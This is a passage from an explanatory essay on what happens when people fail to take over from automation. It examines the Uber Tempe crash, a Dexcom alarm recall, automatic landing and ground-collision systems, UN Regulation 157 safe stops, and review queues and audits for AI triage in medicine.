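The pilots in these three crashes were trying hard to control their aircraft, but in Tempe, Arizona, the person who was supposed to take over was looking elsewhere.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber's operator, in the driver's seat, was responsible for monitoring the road and the automation, keeping her hands near the wheel and a foot above the brake, and taking over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

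| Seconds before impact | What the car did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looked down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian by radar but classified her as a vehicle | Kept looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Changed its classification several times and predicted no collision | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | Calculated that a collision was imminent but held back braking for one second | Kept looking down |
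| About 1 | Continued to hold back braking | Looked up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Took hold of the wheel and began to steer |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph. Its sensors had detected her in time, but the software kept changing its classification between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". With each change it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing. It also couldn't assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian outside a crosswalk.

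Uber had programmed the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the car was supposed to check whether the danger was real or let the operator take over. But the car gave her no alert when the delay began. After the delay, it was designed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it would slow down gradually and sound the alert.

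An alert at the start of the delay would hardly have helped. With 1.2 seconds left before impact and the car travelling at 43 mph, the driver would have had to brake with full force within about a tenth of a second to stop in time. A useful alert would have had to come while the software was still unsure what it had detected.

### Where the operator was looking

While the car was moving on public roads, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. In the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds.

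She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let operators record unusual events. The tablet's data showed no interaction at that time, and streaming records showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. The NTSB found that her personal phone had distracted her.

An attentive operator would probably have had enough time to stop. The pedestrian was in the next lane when the car came out of a curve, 3.9 seconds and 74 metres from the point of impact. The NTSB calculated that a driver who saw her then could have stopped in time by starting to brake with full force within 1.9 seconds. This estimate is cautious because it subtracts the whole stopping time from the time to impact, although a braking car covers less ground than one at constant speed. Based on the distances, the driver would have had about 2.7 seconds to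 start braking.

This happens to match the average takeover time in the driving experiments that Zhang and colleagues combined. Many of those drivers would have reacted too late to stop completely, but they would have hit the pedestrian at a lower speed. An attentive Uber operator should have been quicker, because she would already have been watching the road with a foot above the brake.

The operator could respond to an alert. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned her that it was disengaging, and she took over three seconds later. She did about as well as most people in those experiments, which tested the same thing. But in the crash, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

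### An operator's lapse or a company's?

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation as the probable cause. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight. The NTSB doesn't assign legal liability.

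Streaming a programme while supervising a car is a serious breach of duty, and Uber banned operators from using phones. The attention experiments arguably don't excuse it, since their participants were at least trying to do the job. The NTSB treated the long distraction as a typical effect of complacency. It can be both misconduct and an effect of complacency, since someone who has completed the same route 73 times in automated mode may well be more tempted to look at a phone.

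Uber also had reason to expect this. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, although it checked the in-car videos only occasionally, usually after someone reported a possible violation. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The second person's main job was to record events on a laptop, but that person could also have watched the road.

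The car had a further safeguard, Volvo's own collision system, but Uber disabled it during automated driving because Volvo's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes weren't designed to choose between commands from two systems. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement and found that its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before impact. The system avoided the collision in 17 versions and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a closed-course test, a standard car of the same model also avoided a dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

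### A glucose alarm that made no sound

A medical alarm can fail even when no automation has lost control. Some people with diabetes rely on a handheld receiver to sound an alert when their glucose sensor reads dangerously low or high, so they can treat themselves or get help.

In 2025, Dexcom recalled some of its receivers because their speakers could stop working. According to an FDA database entry, defective foam or an assembly error could break the contact between the speaker and the circuit board. MedTech Dive reported that the recall affected more than 700,000 devices. The sensors still measured glucose correctly, and the receivers still vibrated and displayed alerts.

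The vibration might be enough for someone holding the receiver. Someone asleep with it on a bedside table might not notice, and a parent listening from the next room certainly wouldn't.

The FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitor Receiver Recall* lists at least 56 reported injuries and no reported deaths. It advises users to test the speaker every time they charge the receiver. As with regular checks for hidden failures in aircraft, this reduces how long a broken speaker can go unnoticed, but a speaker that passes the test can still fail the same night.

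Dexcom's *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2025) describes the 56 cases more cautiously, as severe events "potentially associated" with the fault. The events included seizures and loss of consciousness, and everyone recovered. Dexcom had confirmed the speaker fault in 112 complaints.

A user's risk can't be calculated by dividing the 56 injuries by the 700,000 receivers, which gives one in 12,500, because some injuries may have had other causes and some people who were harmed may not have reported it. A broken speaker also does no harm until the user's glucose becomes dangerous, so many users may never have found out that theirs was broken. The injury reports don't show how many times the speaker failed, or how often the vibration was enough to alert the user.

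### Four different failures

"The human failed to take over" can describe four different problems.

| Failure | Example | Would closer attention have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | A receiver with a broken speaker | Only if the user was awake to check the screen |
| Misleading warning | The 737 MAX's false stall warning, or the Air France warning that stopped during the stall | Probably not much, since the crews were already concentrating on flying |
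| Too little time | The alert in Tempe 0.2 seconds before impact | Not after the alert |
| Person not watching | The operator in Tempe | Yes |

An accident can involve more than one of these failures. In Tempe, the car gave no warning while it was tracking the pedestrian, the alert came too late, and the operator wasn't watching. An attentive operator would probably have made up for the missing warning and the late alert. But attention wouldn't be enough for a pilot who has only misleading information, and a patient who is asleep can't pay attention at all.

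The remedies can also conflict. Uber delayed braking to avoid reacting to false alarms, and the delay used up most of the remaining time. Alerting people at the first sign of trouble gives them more time but also more false alarms. The BEA found that brief, harmless stall warnings could damage pilots' trust in real ones. To judge an alarm, a maker therefore needs to test how people respond to it after many false alarms, as well as count the dangers it catches.

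Training has similar limits. Telling operators to put away their phones might have prevented the death in Tempe, but it wouldn't have helped the Lion Air crew decide which alert to deal with first. To find that problem before the crash, Boeing would have had to simulate the faulty sensor with all its effects and watch how pilots responded.

### Why accidents can't give a failure rate

These cases don't show how often people fail to take over. Investigators study the flights that crash, but when a crew corrects the same fault and lands, the only record may be a line in a maintenance log. If two crews crash after a certain fault, the accident reports would look the same whether three crews had that fault or 200 did, but the failure rate would be 67% in the first case and 1% in the second.

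The earlier Lion Air flight is a rare exception, because its data was still on the recorder recovered after the next flight crashed. After landing, the captain of the earlier flight told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light. The automatic trim isn't in the NTSB's summary of what he reported. Without the crash, few people outside the airline might have heard that he had used the cutout switches successfully.

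Uber's crash records have the same bias. Between September 2016 and March 2018, the company recorded 37 crashes and incidents with its cars in automated mode, excluding the Tempe crash. In one of them, an operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. If she had avoided both, Uber presumably would not have recorded her takeover.

Flights that end safely can also give a false picture of how well crews handle faults. Before Air France 447, other crews had lost their airspeed readings and continued without serious trouble, so the existing procedure looked adequate. Only a closer look at those flights showed that crews had often not followed it. The BEA adds that crews often reported such incidents imprecisely, so investigators frequently had no cockpit recording or immediate account from the pilots. A manufacturer that counts every safe landing as a successful intervention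 would credit people with safe outcomes even when the fault simply happened to do no harm.

Uber did collect some of the data needed for a better record. When an operator took over, the tablet prompted her to mark whether the situation had been critical. Counting the takeovers marked critical alongside the crashes would give a rough success rate for the human fallback, although it would leave out dangers that neither the operator nor the car noticed.

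An accident is much stronger evidence against a claim that people will always respond, because a single failure to respond disproves it, whatever the failure rate. Boeing got full credit for an immediate crew response, but none of the three crews responded immediately.

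## What keeps people safe when nobody responds in time?

If a maker can't count on a prompt human response, the machine has to either finish the dangerous part of the task itself or reach a state in which a slow response is safe. An airliner landing in fog has to finish, because it can't stop and wait a few metres above the runway.

### Landing in fog

The FAA's *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations* (2018) describes two kinds of automatic landing system. If a fail-passive system breaks, the aircraft's path and attitude don't change significantly, but the system may be unable to continue the landing, so the pilot normally has to climb away. A fail-operational system can complete the landing after any single failure. It may have three autopilots, so that two can still check each other when one fails.

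Crews generally use a fail-operational system with an alert height, typically between 50 and 200 feet above the runway. If a redundant part fails above that height, they must break off the approach. If one fails below it, the system must still be able to land the aircraft. The aircraft therefore begins the last part of the landing with all its backups working and needs them for only a few seconds.

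Descending the last 200 feet at 12 feet per second takes about 17 seconds, which leaves an autopilot little time to fail. At an invented rate of one failure per 10,000 hours, the chance that it fails during those 17 seconds is about one in two million, and the chance that two independent autopilots both fail is about one in 4.5 trillion. Real autopilots may share a power supply or a radio signal from the runway, so the true chance of both failing is higher, but a short landing is still much easier to protect than a long flight.

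The lowest visibility the FAA allows also depends on the type of system, as the table shows. A rollout system steers the aircraft along the runway after touchdown.

| Landing system | Rollout system | Visibility at touchdown | Visibility halfway along the runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either kind | None | 175 m | 175 m |
| Fail-passive | Either kind | 175 m | 125 m |
| Fail-operational | Fail-passive | 125 m | 125 m |
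| Fail-operational | Fail-operational | 75 m | 75 m |

EASA's *AMC & GM to Part-SPA* (2022) uses the same three distances but assigns them by rollout system and by the height at which the pilot must decide whether to land.

An airliner landing at 140 knots covers 72 metres a second, so a pilot who can see 175 metres sees the next 2.4 seconds of runway. The FAA considers this too little for landing by eye, but enough for a pilot at 50 feet to confirm that the aircraft will touch down in the right place. With 75 metres of visibility, the pilot sees only about one second ahead. A fully fail-operational system doesn't need the pilot to see the runway before touchdown. The FAA keeps the 75-metre limit so that crews can see well enough to steer on the ground at low speed, when they have more time to react.

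Even then, safety depends partly on the crew. The FAA accepts failures that disconnect all the redundant systems below the alert height if such failures are extremely remote and trigger a warning. The reliability also applies only to landings on suitably equipped runways. The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems* (2026) covers approval of aircraft equipment and deals mainly with two kinds of ground-based radio guidance.

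### When the pilot may be unconscious

Garmin's Autoland system can land a small aircraft in an emergency without the pilot. Garmin says the system was first used in an emergency on 20 December 2025, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025). The plane, a twin-engine King Air with two pilots and no passengers, rapidly lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado, according to McMillin's *Super King Air 200 Deploys Garmin Autoland During Depressurization*.

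FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* reports that the pressure problem occurred at 23,000 feet and that Autoland activated itself. Both pilots were conscious and, after some initial confusion, chose to leave the system engaged and monitor it because flying conditions were difficult. It landed them near Denver without injury, and the aircraft flew on to Oklahoma the next day, as Thurber (2025) reported in *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*.

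Automatic activation makes sense for this kind of emergency because lack of oxygen impairs people's judgment, often without their noticing. A system that activated only when the pilots asked for help might activate too late. But as the pilots' confusion shows, activating the system while they can still fly means they have to work out what the aircraft is doing and whether to let it continue.

The flight is good evidence that Autoland can complete a real landing, but it didn't test the system with an unconscious crew, who couldn't have corrected a mistake. One success in one emergency is also compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%, so confidence in Autoland has to come mainly from its design and testing.

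### Pulling up before the ground

Fighter pilots can pass out in hard turns, become disoriented, or focus so much on a target that they forget about the ground. If an F-16 is about to hit the ground, its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulls the jet up without any action by the pilot. Defence Blog notes that the pilot can override it.

Popular Science's *AGCAS technology saves pilots lives* describes two pilots who passed out over Nevada about six months apart. In one case, AGCAS engaged at about 2,600 feet. At a descent rate of 600 feet per second, an invented but plausible figure, a jet would hit the ground from that height in just over four seconds. Even an excellent alarm would not help an unconscious pilot. Edwards AFB reports that the system also saved a foreign trainee who lost consciousness in an F-16.

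Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* puts the count at 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, which may be an older figure. The laboratory says that flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities and that the system can prevent 98% of these. If both percentages are right, the system could prevent nearly three quarters of all F-16 fatalities.

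The saves don't establish the 98% figure, because they don't include crashes that the system failed to prevent or times when it pulled up needlessly. Some may involve conscious pilots who would have recovered on their own. But the case is very strong for the unconscious pilots, who had no other protection in those seconds.

Auto GCAS has a much narrower job than Autoland. It prevents collisions with the ground but doesn't land the jet, so the pilot still has to wake up and fly home. This narrower job also makes it easier to extend to other aircraft. It was added to the F-35 in 2019, and Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, expects it to eventually protect more than 3,200 of those jets.

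### Should automation ever give up?

In *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, Rushby argues that automation should stop handing pilots a situation just when it becomes difficult. Human pilots transfer control explicitly, by saying "your airplane" and "my airplane". Rushby thinks automation should do at least that, and so can't simply disengage. It has to cope with contradictory sensors, the limits of its authority and situations its designers didn't foresee.

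His example is Air France 447. He says that when the airspeed readings failed, automation could have held a steady pitch and thrust, as pilots are told to do, or done better. The accident record supports him, because the aircraft needed very little input to stay level. Automation that kept the wings level and held pitch and thrust for a minute might have prevented the crash.

But automation that never disengages can also persist in an error. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times because it kept acting on readings from a faulty sensor. On Air France 447, by contrast, the computers had detected that the measured speeds disagreed. Staying engaged is therefore safer when the automation can detect a doubtful reading and switch to a method that doesn't depend on it, and most dangerous when it has no indication of an error.

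Rushby notes that such a mode falls outside normal certification concepts. He warns that it must not become a "getout", presumably an excuse for makers to neglect the ordinary system, or a trap that activates when nobody needs it. He adds that the human is sometimes right, so the machine has to accept human input.

An override helps only if pilots can tell when to use it. Suppose automation that stays engaged handles 95 of 100 difficult situations safely, and startled pilots would handle 80. If pilots override the automation in the five bad cases and recover three of them, two accidents remain. If they also override it needlessly in ten good cases and lose control in two of those, the total rises to four. The override then prevents only one accident, while keeping the automation engaged instead of handing control to the pilots prevents 15. Makers should therefore test how well pilots recognise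 automation errors, as well as whether the disconnect button works.

### A car that stops itself

Unlike an aircraft in flight, a car can usually stop. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for automated lane keeping on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. It took effect in January 2021, and United Nations (2020) lists 57 parties to it.

While the system is on, it drives the car and must handle failures as well as ordinary traffic. The car must monitor whether the driver is available to take over. It asks her to take over if she leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles her belt. It must also treat her as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking, head movement or use of the controls, in the last 30 seconds.

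The table shows what could happen if a driver fell asleep at 130 km/h. It assumes that the monitoring takes as long as the rules allow, and that the car then brakes as soon and as hard as the rules normally permit.

| Time after she falls asleep | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | Starts a warning because she seems unavailable |
| 45 seconds | Asks her to take over |
| 49 seconds | Makes the request more urgent, with a vibration or other physical warning |
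| 55 seconds | Starts to stop by itself |
| 64 seconds | Comes to a standstill |

The car would travel a little over two kilometres in that time, but it would be driving itself throughout. In the previous sections, a person who needed more than ten seconds had failed as a fallback. Here, the car stops with its hazard lights on if she takes that long. Her takeover time affects how often the car stops much more than whether it crashes.

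For a known event, such as its motorway exit, the car has to request a takeover early enough that it can stop before reaching it if the driver doesn't respond. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks, it has to ask as soon as it detects the problem. It normally has to wait at least ten seconds after asking before it begins the automatic stop, but it may begin at once after a severe failure.

These rules protect the driver less well against problems that the car misses. If its sensors don't detect a fallen load, there is no request and no planned stop. The operator in Tempe would probably have counted as available, because she was awake and moving. The regulation therefore also requires the car to avoid certain collisions by itself, and uses a competent and careful human driver as the standard in other situations. It doesn't set an overall accuracy figure.

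A severe failure can also damage the car's ability to stop. The regulation allows the car to fall short of some requirements in that case, but it must still aim to give the driver a safe handover. An automatic stop that works after a loss of power or braking needs backups for those functions, much like a fail-operational autopilot.

### When stopping is dangerous

A stationary car in a motorway lane is a hazard to everyone behind it. If a following driver takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, she needs about 181 metres to stop from 130 km/h and 57 metres from 60 km/h. Approaching a bend or the top of a hill, she may not see that far ahead.

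The first version of Regulation 157 limited automated lane keeping to 60 km/h. The version that took effect in January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h the car must be able to change lanes during an emergency stop. It has to choose the stopping place that minimizes risk under the circumstances, such as a hard shoulder. If it can't get there, it may still have to stop in its own lane.

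Whether a damaged car should stop at once or continue to a safer place depends on the risk of each. As an invented example, suppose that stopping in the lane carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious collision, and driving on with a weakened sensor carries a 1 in 10,000 chance per kilometre. Driving to an emergency bay five kilometres away is then half as risky as stopping in the lane, while driving to one 20 kilometres away is twice as risky. A car that has completely lost its forward view should not drive even five kilometres to reach a bay.

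An aircraft cannot pull over and stop, so its automation has to keep working until it lands, which may take half an hour. An insulin pump that reverts to a background dose can safely go longer without a response from its user than a car in a traffic lane can, but not indefinitely. A maker who calls a fallback "safe" should therefore state how long it stays safe and what has to happen before then.

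### When nobody answers a case

Software that sorts cases also needs a plan for when nobody responds. If it defers a scan that no clinician then reads, it still has to do something, even if it only leaves the scan in the queue.

In the mammography simulation of Bernstein and colleagues, the machine sent 29,009 exams to radiologists, and 641 of them involved cancer. If 5% of the exams went unanswered, about 1,450 women would be waiting, including about 32 with cancer. Treating the unanswered exams as normal would miss those 32 cancers. Recalling all the women would catch the cancers that follow-up tests could find, but would call back about 1,420 women without cancer, or 44 for each cancer. Holding the exams and alerting another radiologist would probably be best, since a delay of a few days rarely matters in screening.

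The eye-disease test IDx-DR has a default of this kind, because the clinic must not assume that a patient with poor photographs is healthy. Prescriptions are harder, because a patient could be harmed by taking a drug she shouldn't or by running out of one she needs. For a blood-pressure drug she has taken safely for years, a few days' supply might be a sensible default while a doctor reviews the request.

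Urgent cases need a deadline, which the hospital should set by working backwards from when treatment must start to prevent harm. Suppose a chest X-ray may show a collapsed lung, treatment has to begin within an hour, and arranging it takes 20 minutes. A clinician then has 40 minutes to read the X-ray. The software could alert a second clinician after 15 minutes and phone the doctor on call after 25. If nobody has answered after 40 minutes, it should direct staff to treat the patient as an urgent case until someone examines her.

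Small increases in workload can make such deadlines useless. In the earlier example, five reviewers can together judge 60 cases an hour. If 50 cases arrived each hour, fewer than one in 1,000 would wait more than 40 minutes, but if 58 arrived, almost one in four would wait that long.

Having the machine decide fewer cases doesn't help overloaded reviewers, because the rest go to them. A screening service can shorten the queue by taking in fewer cases rather than lowering the confidence cutoff. If the machine defers 10% of cases and reviewers can handle 50 deferrals an hour, the service should cut its intake from 1,000 cases an hour to about 500. It would lose half its output, but its error rate would stay within the range it had tested. An emergency department can't turn patients away so easily, so it needs reserve staff.

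### Auditing accepted cases

Deadlines and defaults don't help with silent errors, because those cases never reach a person. To find these errors, a hospital can mix some cases the machine accepted into its reviewers' normal queue, without marking them or showing the machine's answer. If reviewers knew that the machine had cleared a scan, they might look less carefully.

A random sample gives a fair estimate of the error rate but finds few errors. At 90% coverage, the *ShiftGuard* image classifier made 281 errors on 9,000 accepted images. An audit of 300 of those images chosen at random would find about nine errors. Choosing the 300 from the 1,000 accepted images with the lowest scores would find about 55, which would be much more useful for learning what kinds of mistake the classifier makes.

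But a hospital that audited only low-scoring images would never find the eight errors among the 5,000 images on which the classifier was most confident, or notice if there were suddenly 80. It could instead audit 150 images from the low-scoring group and 150 from the other 8,000. It would then have to weight the two results by group size, because simply adding the errors together would make the classifier look far worse than it is.

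### Planted cases

Even a well-designed audit depends on reviewers noticing errors. A hospital can measure whether they do by planting cases with known answers in the queue. This tests attention more directly than a camera that watches a driver, which can establish that her eyes are open but not what she notices.

Evans and colleagues did this with their hidden mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer. The radiologists missed 15 of those, so the true miss rate is plausibly between 18% and 45%. The 14 radiologists saw an average of fewer than four planted cancers each, so the test measured the service's performance but couldn't be used to tell which radiologists were inattentive.

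Such a test also helps correct an audit. If reviewers find seven missed cancers among the exams that a machine has cleared, and they notice 70% of planted cases, the real number is probably about ten. The uncertainty in the 70% alone gives a range of about 9 to 13.

Testing one person's attention during a single shift takes many more planted cases. Suppose an attentive reviewer catches 90% of them and a tired one catches 60%. If each shift included ten planted cases and missing three or more triggered an alert, the test would flag the tired reviewer 83% of the time and wrongly flag the attentive one 7% of the time. But a reviewer who judges 12 cases an hour sees only 96 in an eight-hour shift, so the test would take up about a tenth of her time. It is more practical for work in which each case takes a few seconds than for mammography.

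Frequent planted cases may also improve reviewers' attention as well as measure it. Radiologists in the Evans experiment found a larger share of cancers when cancers were common, and people supervising automation caught more of its failures when its reliability kept changing. Planting cases could be a safeguard, although it might also cause more false alarms. If a hospital stopped planting cases once the system was approved, it could no longer assume that its reviewers performed as well as they had in the test.
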